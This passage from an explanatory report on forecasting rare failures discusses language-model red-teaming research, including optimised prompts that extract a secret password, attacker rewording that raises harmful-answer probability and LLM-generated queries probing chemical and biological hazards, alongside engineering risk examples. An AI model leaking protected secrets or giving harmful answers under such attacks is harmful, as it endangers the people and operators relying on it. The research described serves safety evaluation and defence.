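3. Keep the ten highest scores, and estimate the share *S* of all queries that would score higher than each of them. For the highest of 900 scores, this share is about one in 900.
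4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, to those ten points.
5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use. This gives a score of −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability through *p* = e^(−e^(−*ψ*)).

Suppose the line fitted to 900 queries gives a score of −2.5 for the riskiest query in 90 and −2.2 for the riskiest in 900. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.3, so the forecast for the riskiest in 90,000 is −1.6. These scores mean that the riskiest query in 900 produces the behaviour about once in 8,300 answers, and the riskiest in 90,000 is expected to produce it about once in 140. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 900 queries would very probably not have seen the behaviour.

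A straight line on this scale corresponds to a shape of zero, so Jones and colleagues assume a value for the parameter that the port's engineer could not determine from 50 years of data. In the sea-wall example, the same assumption would have produced an answer of 10 metres without any evidence that the shape was zero. Jones and colleagues had a theoretical reason for the assumption, by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, but the better defence is that they could check the forecasts.

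### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another language model wrote 100,000 queries about each one, designed to elicit harmful information, and the researchers split them into small test sets and larger sets that represented real use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

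Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 3,000. The typical forecast was useful, but some were very wrong. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error was often small in absolute terms.

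The researchers compared their straight-line method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. The scores of common queries were evidently less informative about the riskiest queries than the top ten scores were.

The difference was larger when they forecast how often a query would exceed a given danger level, such as a 50% chance of producing a particular harmful keyword. Forecasts from the straight line were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and those from the bell curve by about 3.7. A modest error in the height of the tail becomes a large error in frequency, just as a small change in shape turned a 10-metre flood from a 500-year event into an 11,000-year one.

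They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when every query receives a single answer:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_n)

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no query is particularly dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, or a keyword within it, because calculating it takes little compute. A model could give the same information in other words, so this measure understates the real risk. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would exceed a 50% chance of eliciting useful instructions. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from 1,000 queries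 to a billion would require forecasting six orders of magnitude beyond it.

### Measuring the risk of a single query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, worked on measuring complete answers with less computation. They first showed how much risk we can miss by checking only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test and recorded each model's most likely answer to each request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

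Another AI model judged whether the answers were harmful, and at this scale even a very accurate judge can flag safe answers as failures. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that produced only safe answers would still appear to have produced a harmful one. Angell and colleagues accept that judges make mistakes. Judging errors probably don't explain all of the large increases, since the results differed so much between models, but the smallest probabilities should be treated with some caution.

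To avoid sampling thousands of answers, they used importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching results. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

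Rewording a request sometimes changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found this by having another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. A low probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the request is safe.

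They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the worst query in the other 70%. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is

1 − *F*(*τ*)^*n*

If one test query in 1,000 exceeds the limit, for example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will do so is 63%. The predictions were close to the results, but this was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. Angell and colleagues used the observed shares and did not extend the tail, so their formula gives zero probability to any risk above the highest in the test. The random split also put rewrites of nearly every request on both sides, so the new queries were new wordings of familiar requests rather than new kinds of request.

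### When the test lacks a kind of failure

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what goes wrong when a kind of failure occurs in use but not in the test. They separated the error of Jones and colleagues' forecast into several parts. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. If the true tail curves away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. A kind of input missing from the test makes the forecast too low.

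In the example with 900 test queries, extending the line gave a highest probability of about 1 in 140 among 90,000 queries. If one query in 20,000 contained a trick that works half the time, the test would have only a 4% chance of including such a query, but 90,000 queries would include four or five on average. The true highest probability would then be at least 50%, yet the ten highest test scores could form a perfectly straight line and show no sign of the trick.

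Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates when they used messages that real users had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of messages, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

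In a controlled test, researchers told a model to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it. Most of the prompts used ordinary tricks, but 0.32% ended in text that an algorithm had optimised to make the model reveal the password. A test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of the optimised prompts, while a set of 891 usually contained some. When the researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of trick and the later prompts from the others, the forecast's average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

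A better formula cannot help if the common queries contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead changed the model so that its failures would be easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger set that represented real use. They measured the error in using the small set to forecast the worst cases in the larger one, and adjusted the model to reduce it.

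A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version of the password experiment without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a prompt's risk.

With this protection, the squared error for new passwords fell by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training to reduce leaks lowered it by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecast without changing the model. In a simulated maze where about one layout in 670 was full of traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training did about as well.

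The factor of 60 is probably less useful than it sounds, because training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and hardly anyone needs an accurate forecast of a probability that low. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible is a better test of whether predictability can improve separately from safety. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 for passwords and 3.2 for the toxic messages, so typical errors shrank by about half.

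This method still needs examples of rare dangers. The new passwords and mazes contained the same kinds of rare danger as the training sets, and Schwarzer and Niekum did not test kinds missing from the training sets. Training can make the model's response to a rare trick more predictable from ordinary prompts, but only if someone knows the trick and includes it in the training set.

### Why queries fit the theory better than disasters

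A language model in a test comes much closer to the theory's conditions than an oil platform does. Its parameters stay fixed, so a query's elicitation probability doesn't change from day to day. The testers can draw queries independently at random, which avoids the problem of several exceedances from one storm, and they can draw 100,000 of them to see whether the line stays straight. They can also repeat the same query thousands of times, whereas nobody can rerun a day on a drilling platform to count how often it ends in a blowout.

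An engineer with fifty years of sea-level records has only one history, recorded while the climate was changing. In industry, safety equipment can also keep the most extreme values out of the record, much as the engineers' shutdowns made the compressor's vibration look less dangerous. Suppose a relief valve opens whenever the pressure in a tank reaches 50 bar. All the logged readings stop near 50, and a curve fitted to them would probably have an upper bound there, even if the pressure could rise to 80 bar when the valve sticks.

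Many accidents don't correspond to a high value of any one measurement. A blowout may result from a misread test, a weak cement seal and a delayed decision, none of them unusual on its own. Extreme value theory could still help estimate, for example, the highest pressure the well is likely to produce, but the chance of the whole sequence depends on people and equipment that the pressure record doesn't cover.

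Language models lose some of their advantage in public use, as developers update them and people give them new kinds of work. Jones and colleagues did not study such distribution shifts. They also point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. An attacker who tries one wording after another and keeps whatever works is not drawing at random from a fixed population, and might reach a one-in-a-million query in far fewer than a million attempts.

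Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities during use and updating the forecast as those probabilities change. This should reveal a gradual rise in risk before the first serious failure, which a count of failures could not do. It would not give warning of a new jailbreak that works on its first attempt.

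## Can physics, simulation and near misses stand in for missing data?

When a record contains no sign of a danger, information about it has to come from somewhere else. DNV wants engineers to use physics to rule out predictions that physical laws forbid and to simulate failures that have not happened yet, then train fast models on the simulation results. Safety managers also collect near misses, which are real events that went part of the way to an accident. Each of these sources adds an assumption, and the accident record usually has too little data to check it.

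### Ruling out impossible predictions

An engineer may know something about a curve without knowing its formula. DNV describes three constraints that often apply to physical systems:

- A bounded function never passes a known limit, so *f*(*x*) ≤ *b*. A wind turbine, for example, cannot extract more energy than the wind contains.
- A monotone function never decreases, so *f*′(*x*) ≥ 0. Adding weight to a beam never makes it bend less.
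- A convex function never becomes less steep, so *f*″(*x*) ≥ 0. The force of the wind rises faster and faster as its speed increases.

The data in the earlier example follow *x*² from 0 to 1. If the curve is monotone, its value at *x* = 2 is at least 1, which rules out the Gaussian process's prediction of 0. If it is also convex, the value is at least 3, because the slope is 2 at *x* = 1 and cannot decrease after that. Adding an upper bound of 5 gives a range of 3 to 5, which contains the true value of 4. But for the valve that is fully open at *x* = 1, the convexity assumption is wrong, and the range excludes the true value of 1.

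*Gaussian Processes with Linear Operator Inequality Constraints* (Agrell, 2019) shows how to build known constraints into a Gaussian process so that it keeps only the curves that obey them. In one example, the true curve rises in an S shape between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and the model is fitted to seven points, all at *x* = 0.6 or below. Without constraints, it predicts a value of about 0 at *x* = 1, with a 95% range of roughly −1 to 1, while the true value is 0.98. Requiring the curve to keep rising and to stay below a known upper bound leaves only values between 0.86 and 1.24 there.

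A computer cannot enforce a constraint at every point on a curve, so Agrell enforces it at a few chosen points, 17 for monotonicity and 3 for the bounds in this example. The constraint then very probably holds everywhere else, but this is not guaranteed. Statisticians are still developing such methods, as in *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions* (2026).

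Agrell's method also calculates how probable the constraint is given the data. A very low probability suggests the engineer's assumption is wrong. This check works only where there are data, so it could not reveal the valve's limit.

### Approximating a slow simulator

Engineers who know the equations that govern a system can simulate its failures instead of waiting for them. But a detailed simulation can take days, which is too slow for an operator who has minutes to decide. There are also too many possible situations to simulate them all in advance. Ten inputs with ten settings each have 10 billion combinations, which would take more than a million years to run one after another at an hour each.

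DNV therefore recommends simulating a limited number of cases and training a surrogate, or fast approximation, on the results. It prefers an emulator, a surrogate that reproduces every simulated result exactly and gives an uncertainty estimate for the cases in between. A Gaussian process can do both.

An emulator's accuracy depends heavily on which cases are simulated. DNV illustrates this with 15 runs of an invented function of two inputs. Changing one input at a time happened to pick points with nearly equal results, so the emulator matched all 15 but was badly wrong between them. Spreading the runs randomly over both inputs worked better. Adaptive sampling started with five runs and added each new one where the emulator's uncertainty was greatest.

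For safety, DNV would concentrate the runs near the boundary between safe conditions and failure. Suppose a crane fails above some load between 0 and 1,000 tonnes. An engineer can find the limit to within a tonne in ten runs by simulating 500 tonnes, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and continuing to halve the range. Trying every whole number of tonnes would take about a thousand runs. The shortcut relies on a monotone constraint, meaning that a crane that fails at one load also fails at every heavier one. A compressor that shakes violently only near its resonant speed doesn't meet this constraint, so halving the range could miss the danger.

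An emulator is trained only on simulated results, so it can estimate how far it might be from the simulator but not how far the simulator is from the real system. Validating surrogates is also very difficult, according to Parhizkar and Mosleh (2021) in *Guided Probabilistic Simulation of Complex Systems Toward Rare and Extreme Events*.

### The car that failed the moose test

In 1997, Mercedes-Benz launched a small car, the A-class. The Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* put it through the "moose test", a sudden swerve like one to avoid an animal, and the car rolled over at a fairly low speed. DNV recounts that Mercedes first played down the problem. It later recalled the cars it had sold, suspended sales for three months, redesigned the chassis and suspension, and added electronic stability control. The delay cost about 300 million Deutschmarks, or 12% of the original development cost.

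A new model has no accident record to learn from, but the basic mechanics of tipping are short. In a turn of radius *r* at speed *v*, a car of mass *m* experiences an outward force of *mv*²/*r*. This force acts at the height *h* of the centre of mass and tends to tip the car, while the weight *mg* acts at half the car's track width, *b*, and holds it down. The car tips when

*mv*²*h*/*r* > *mgb*, or *v* > √(*grb*/*h*)

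The tyres lose their grip when the outward force exceeds the friction, *μmg*, which happens when

*v* > √(*μgr*)

A car therefore slides before it tips if *μ* is less than *b*/*h*, and tips first if *μ* is greater. Sliding is usually the safer outcome. Suppose *b* and *h* are both 75 centimetres and the turn has a radius of 20 metres. The car tips at about 50 km/h. If *μ* is 0.9, it starts to slide at 48 km/h and stays upright. If grippier tyres raise *μ* to 1.1, it would not slide until 53 km/h, so it would tip first.

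A margin of 2 or 3 km/h would be a good reason for more tests. DNV argues that, before anyone built the A-class, it should have been fairly simple to find the lowest speed at which it could tip. DNV accepts that a real car is more complicated than the rigid one the formula assumes. The formula also assumes a steady turn, whereas in the moose test the driver swerves one way and then back, which rocks the body on its suspension. A car could satisfy the formula and still fail the test, so the formula is more useful for identifying suspect designs than for clearing safe ones.

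DNV adds that adaptive sampling would most probably have found the dangerous combination of speed and turn, because it tends to explore the edges of the operating range. That is plausible, but DNV says so in hindsight and did not simulate the car. Mercedes's engineers surely knew why cars tip, but they seem to have missed this particular manoeuvre, and physics can't help with a situation that nobody thinks to check.

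### Making failures common, then correcting for it

A systematic search can find failures, but estimating their probability is harder. The counting rule also applies to simulated failures, so plain random testing needs a great many runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) makes this point about testing AI agents.

Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used on language models, needs far fewer. It simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. If *p*(*x*) is the assumed probability density of the conditions *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the density used for sampling, then

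*P*(failure) ≈ average of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) if *x* causes a failure, and 0 otherwise]

where the average is over conditions drawn from *q*. The estimate is right on average as long as *q* can produce every failure that *p* allows.

Suppose a structure fails when a standard normal variable exceeds 5, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Estimating this probability with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about 350 million ordinary samples. Now draw the samples from a bell curve centred on 5 instead of 0. About half of them are failures, and each has the weight

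*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = e^(12.5 − 5*x*)

A sample at 5 gets a weight of about 4 in a million, and one at 6 gets about 25 in a billion. The variance of a single weighted result, divided by the square of the true probability, is about 5.7. Dividing that by 0.1² gives about 570, the number of samples needed for a 10% error.

This method needs far fewer samples, but any error in the assumed tail carries over to the answer. If the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the structure fails almost ten times as often as estimated. If the true distribution has the same standard deviation but a fatter tail (Student's *t* with five degrees of freedom), the structure fails about once in 1,500 cases, over 2,000 times as often as estimated. In both cases, the 570 samples would still give an answer near 3 in 10 million, with an apparent error of only 10%.

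Schwarzer and Niekum describe importance sampling and extrapolation as the two usual ways to estimate rare risks. In engineering, the two methods are often steps in the same calculation. The port from the earlier example would need to know how likely each flood height is before it could simulate what the floods do to its sea wall, and it would get those probabilities from a curve fitted to 50 years of data.

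### Testing a car in hostile traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) uses importance sampling to test automated cars. Most of the simulated vehicles around the car behave like vehicles in recorded traffic. At certain moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of the surrounding vehicles makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. If a crash follows, the researchers weight it by the probability of the whole sequence of moves in ordinary traffic, divided by its probability in the test.

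Training that network is also a rare-event problem. The team, two of whose members wrote the "curse of rarity" paper, trained it only on moments when a crash was possible. In a separate exercise, they trained a network to make the car crash as often as possible. The network learned the task when they left out the moments when no crash was possible, which made up 99.3% of the time steps. The same algorithm made no progress when it used all the data.

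In the basic simulation, the car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1 in 6 million tests in ordinary traffic and 1 in 300 in hostile traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within their margins of error. The table shows how many tests each approach needs to estimate that rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Hostile traffic | Times fewer |
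|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on physical tracks among virtual vehicles, so it could collide with them without any physical impact.

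The agreement between the two estimates is good evidence that the weighting works, but both use the same model of how people drive, so it does not show that the crash rate is right for real roads. Feng and colleagues also varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, and they suggest adding weather and temporary changes to the road later. Two of the hazards behind Waymo's 2026 recalls were standing water and freeway construction zones, and testing against more hostile traffic in this simulator would not have revealed either.

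A simulator needs to model how hazards are related, as well as include more of them. Li and colleagues note that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently, so a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility rarely occur together in simulation. Suppose the road is slippery 1% of the time and visibility is poor 1% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 moments. If heavy rain causes half of each, they coincide about once in 200, a difference that the number of simulated miles would not reveal.

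### Simulating a once-in-a-millennium heatwave

Weather offers a better check on rare-event simulation because a simple climate model is fast enough to run tens of thousands of times. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often extreme week-long heatwaves occur over France and the American Midwest in PlaSim, a physics-based climate model. They simulated 50,000 summers as a reference, then tried to reproduce the results with 400.

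Their method copies promising simulations and stops the others. Suppose a heatwave happens in 1 summer in 1,000, and the weather must pass through three stages to reach it, with a 1 in 10 chance of passing each stage. An ordinary set of 400 simulated summers has a 67% chance of containing no such heatwave. If the researchers pause at each stage, drop the simulations that have not reached it, and copy the rest until there are 400 again, about 40 will pass each stage. Multiplying the three proportions gives an estimated probability of about 1 in 1,000.

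The difficulty is deciding which simulations to copy. An older version of the method copies those that are already hot, but a hot day in early July is a poor predictor of a heatwave in August. Lancelin and colleagues trained an AI weather model on 100 years of PlaSim data and used its forecasts to choose among the simulations. PlaSim still computed the weather, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for the copying.

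With 400 simulations, the method matched the reference for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. Estimates from the older copying method levelled off beyond return periods of about 100 years, which would wrongly suggest that heatwaves could get no hotter. Extreme value theory gave ranges that included the right answer, but for a return period of about 10,000 years they were up to four times as wide as the new method's.

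When the researchers used the AI model without PlaSim to produce 50,000 summers, it got even ten-year heatwaves wrong. It was still good enough to rank the simulations, and a bad ranking mostly wastes computing time rather than biasing the answer. This seems a sensible way to use a data-driven model for rare events, because the final probabilities don't depend on the model's ability to extrapolate.

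For heatwaves expected once in 10,000 years, the method generally needed about 100 times less computation than plain simulation, although by one measure the saving for France was much smaller, peaking at a factor of 25. These results are for heatwaves simulated in PlaSim. Lancelin and colleagues did not test how well the rarest of these match real heatwaves, and there is no 50,000-year record to compare them with.

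### Turning ordinary hurricanes into Sandy

Emergency planners sometimes need an example of a disaster more than its probability. Hurricane Sandy did enormous damage in 2012 after an unusual westward turn into the US east coast. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes to the weather that would have made other hurricanes make a similar turn.

They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections. Its software can calculate how a small change in the starting weather would alter the forecast days later. Starting from the real conditions, the researchers adjusted them 1,000 times, each time reducing the quantity

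*J* = (forecast pressure level − target)² + *α* · (average squared change to the starting weather) + penalty for noise

where the pressure level is measured near the place where Sandy came ashore. A larger *α* keeps the starting weather closer to what really happened.

Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022. In the altered forecast, it turned west and reached the mid-Atlantic coast after two days, with a central pressure of 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940. Four other hurricanes also became Sandy-like storms in altered forecasts, with pressures of 922 to 936 hPa. The most important changes were to the jet stream around Fiona rather than to the hurricane itself.

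A search that goes straight to the worst case doesn't show how likely these storms are. Importance sampling can correct for how it chose conditions because the probability of each one is known, but this search provides no weights for such a correction. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size to Fiona's starting weather, none produced anything like the altered storm. The cold air that strengthened it was also near the record for the time of year. The storm's strength depends on the researchers' choice of *α* as well, and multiplying *α* by ten weakened the storm to 950 hPa.

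The model was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Its unaltered forecast put Fiona's pressure at 976 to 987 hPa, while the real storm was at about 930 to 935 hPa. Finer versions of NeuralGCM gave similar results for the altered storm, but they were still fairly coarse. Hakim and Agrawal want to repeat the test in a detailed traditional model. They also suggest adding such artificial storms to the training data of AI weather models. These storms could supply the strong examples that FourCastNet lacked in the withheld-storm experiment, but an AI model trained on them would also learn any mistakes they contain.

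### When near misses multiply the data

Near misses have an advantage over simulated failures, which is that they really happened. They help most when they lie on the same causal path as the accident, so that

accident rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes an accident

Suppose an offshore platform has two well-control incidents a year, and 1 in 1,000 becomes a blowout. Measuring the blowout rate to within 10% by direct counting would take 100 blowouts, or 50,000 years of operation. Counting 100 incidents takes 50 years, or one year across 50 similar platforms. Engineers can then estimate the chance of escalation by testing the equipment that is supposed to prevent it.

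This works only if the equipment behaves in a real incident as it does in a test. Suppose one incident in 50 results from poor maintenance, which has also left the safety equipment with a 50% chance of working. About 1.1% of incidents then become blowouts instead of 0.1%, so the platform would have one every 46 years on average instead of every 500. Tests on well-maintained equipment would not reveal this higher risk.

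Road safety researchers have a similar difficulty with time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. Li and colleagues report that values close to zero are a clear warning, but researchers don't agree on how dangerous values between 1 and 2.5 seconds are. Many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the relationship between time to collision and crashes varies from place to place. Li and colleagues consider such measures reliable for ranking situations by severity, but not for estimating how many crashes will happen.

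### A good injury record before a blowout

On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Managers from BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on this record.

Bayes' theorem explains how such a record can be true and still say little about blowouts:

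odds of poor well control after seeing the record = odds before × *P*(good record | poor well control) / *P*(good record | sound well control)

Handrails, gloves and careful lifting prevent most everyday injuries, but they don't seal a well. If rigs with poor well control are as likely as other rigs to have a good injury record, the last fraction is 1 and the record is no evidence either way. Even if 90% of rigs with good well control and 60% of those with poor control have a good injury record, such a record lowers the odds of poor well control by only a third.

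A more relevant warning had come from another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, in December 2009. Its crew accepted a pressure test that seemed to show the well was sealed, but oil and gas then entered it. They closed the well in time. The presidential commission that investigated the Gulf disaster found that Transocean had not adequately passed on the lessons to the Deepwater Horizon's crew. A statistical model might have treated this as one incident among many, but an investigator could see that the same sequence might end in a blowout.

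The precursors that Norway's regulator tracks, such as gas leaks, are much closer to major accidents. Lootz and colleagues report that these indicators clearly improved up to 2023. Companies investigated near misses and used the findings to improve maintenance, procedures and training, and Lootz and colleagues believe this contributed significantly to the improvement. That is plausible, but other changes over the same decades make it hard to say how much it contributed.

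Even so, they say that precursor events give too little information about the uncertainties and possible surprises of future catastrophes. The regulator has to choose in advance which kinds of event to count, and a disaster could begin with something not on the list.

### What a simulator leaves out

The substitutes do not help equally with every kind of missing event.

| Substitute | Recorded rare events | Unseen extremes | New-mechanism events |
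|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constraints | Reduce the data needed | Limit the possible predictions, if the constraint still holds | Can mislead, because a new mechanism may break the constraint |
| Simulation with surrogates and adaptive sampling | Adds examples | Finds where failure begins, if the equations still hold | Only if the simulator includes the mechanism |
| Importance sampling | Gives probabilities with far fewer runs | Gives probabilities, if the assumed tail is right | Only if the simulator includes the mechanism |
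| Artificial extremes | Add variations on real events | Provide examples without probabilities | Only if the simulator includes the mechanism |
| Near misses | Multiply the data, if they share a causal path | Help if their severity can be measured and extrapolated | Can reveal a mechanism before it causes an accident |

A simulator can produce an accident that has never happened if the accident is a new combination of things the simulator already represents. It might miss an accident like the loss of Falcon Heavy's core booster, which ran out of ignition fluid while landing. If the landing simulator had treated ignition fluid as unlimited, the booster would never have run out, even in a million simulated landings. Importance sampling could not have helped, because there would have been no rare case to sample more often. If the simulator had tracked the fluid, a search for failed landings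 might have found the problem before the launch.

Engineers have to simplify a simulator to make it usable. Parhizkar and Mosleh warn that the paths to rare failures often lie at or beyond the limits of what engineers know, and that simplifications can easily hide them. They propose software that steers simulations towards failure. An earlier tool of this kind, developed for NASA, found possible problems in Space Shuttle launches much faster than unguided simulation did. However, steering can only find failures that the simulator can produce.

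A near miss happens in the real system, so it can reveal a mechanism that nobody thought to simulate. But near misses still provide little evidence about AI in the offshore industry. Lootz and colleagues say the regulator knows less about AI than about other technologies, partly because incidents involving AI are not reported, investigated and studied.

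## How should safety-critical decisions use a model that is weak on rare events?

An operator who cannot measure a rare risk still has to decide whether to shut down the plant. Suppose a shutdown costs *C* and prevents a disaster that would cost *L*. If the probability of the disaster is *p*, carrying on has an expected loss of *pL*, so shutting down is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/*L*

If a shutdown causes a loss of 1 unit and a disaster causes a loss of 10,000, a shutdown is justified when the probability of disaster exceeds 1 in 10,000. If shutdowns prevent only half of disasters, this threshold rises to 1 in 5,000, because the average loss avoided per disaster falls to 5,000.

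A rough estimate of the event's probability is good enough if it is far from the threshold for a shutdown. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the model may be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. An estimate above 1 in 100 justifies a shutdown, because the true probability must be above the threshold, while an estimate below 1 in a million does not, because the true probability must be below it. For estimates in between, the true probability could be on either side, so the estimate alone doesn't settle the decision.

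An operator can still calculate an answer by weighting the possible probabilities. If 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 are equally likely to be the true probability, the average is about 1 in 300, over 30 times the threshold of 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that average comes from the highest figure, and even a 1% chance that the true probability is 1 in 100 would be enough to reach the threshold. Uncertainty about a disaster is therefore often a reason for caution. But the operator has to judge how much weight to give the worst case, because the record that left the estimate so uncertain can't supply that weight.

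Caution can also be wasteful, because if the true probability is 1 in a million, each shutdown costs 1 and avoids an expected loss of only 0.01. The rule also assigns a cost to deaths, which an operator has no right to set alone. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) argues that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work out together how much risk is tolerable. Tolerating less risk protects people but can block useful inventions.

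### Protection that needs no exact probability

The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends treating a learned model as an unreliable component and building a safe system around it. Engineers can do this in several ways without knowing exactly how likely a disaster is.

A safety margin makes a structure stronger than the worst expected conditions require. The record gust at the wind turbine is 45 metres per second. Blades designed for 1.5 times the load of that gust could survive one of 55, whether such a gust comes once a century or once in 10,000 years. Stronger blades are heavier and cost more. Blades with this margin would still break in a gust of 60, which produces 1.8 times the load of the record gust, and the margin might not cover a different danger, such as ice.

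Independent layers of protection are meant to prevent any single failure from causing a disaster. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of nuclear plants, which have emergency cooling, a containment building, trained operators and emergency plans. If three layers each fail in 1 emergency in 100, and they fail independently, all three fail in 1 emergency in a million. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100 to within 10% takes about 10,000 trials, compared with about 100 million for a rate of 1 in a million.

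Each layer costs money to install and maintain, and may cause unnecessary shutdowns. The layers may also share a weakness, like the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli examined. A power cut might disable every layer at once, and two neural networks trained on the same images may miss the same pedestrian. Radar is a better second layer for a camera because it works differently, but the National Academies committee warns that added safeguards may not fully compensate for a model that has degraded or fails to recognise its input.

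Companies often count a human supervisor as a layer of protection. Lootz and colleagues report that many experts and managers in Norway's offshore industry say their AI systems will be safe because a person can always step in. They cite research showing that people who monitor a system for a long time lose track of what is happening and become less able to intervene. Deep neural networks can make this worse, because their predictions are often better but harder to interpret. Companies consult users during development, but sometimes late or mainly about normal operations. A supervisor who has only seen the system work may not be able to intervene effectively in an emergency.

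Restricting where and when a model operates keeps it away from conditions it has not learned. A robotaxi company might suspend service in snow, which costs it fares and leaves passengers without a ride. This protection fails if the system doesn't detect that conditions have changed, and detectors of unfamiliar inputs offer no general guarantee that it will. Even if it detects the new conditions, it may be too late to leave them, as when fog surrounds a ship far from port.

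A fallback controller takes over when the learned one gets close to danger. Suppose a neural network drives a train, and a fixed rule applies the brakes when the distance to an obstacle falls to the stopping distance,

*v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 30 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the train needs 450 metres to stop. Engineers can check this rule at every speed, which would be far harder for the neural network.

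The fallback makes some journeys slower and requires a second controller. It can also fail if its assumptions are wrong. Wet leaves on the track might halve the deceleration and so double the stopping distance to 900 metres, and a rule that assumes 450 would then brake too late. If the rule gets its distance to an obstacle from a learned camera system, and that system misses a person on the track, the rule will not apply the brakes. A fallback also needs a safe state to reach, and stopping is not a safe option for an aircraft in flight.

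Some designs instead switch to the fallback when the model's estimated uncertainty is high. Lab Manager, a trade publication, lists this approach among experts' recommendations. A fixed physical limit seems a safer trigger where one exists, because neural networks can make predictions with very high confidence on inputs far from their training data.

### Combining guarantees with probabilities

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, examined how five industries decide that a system is safe enough. In deterministic analysis, engineers choose a severe accident, assume pessimistic conditions and check whether the system survives. A nuclear reactor's core must stay undamaged after a major coolant pipe breaks, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at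 the most critical point of take-off, however rarely engines fail.

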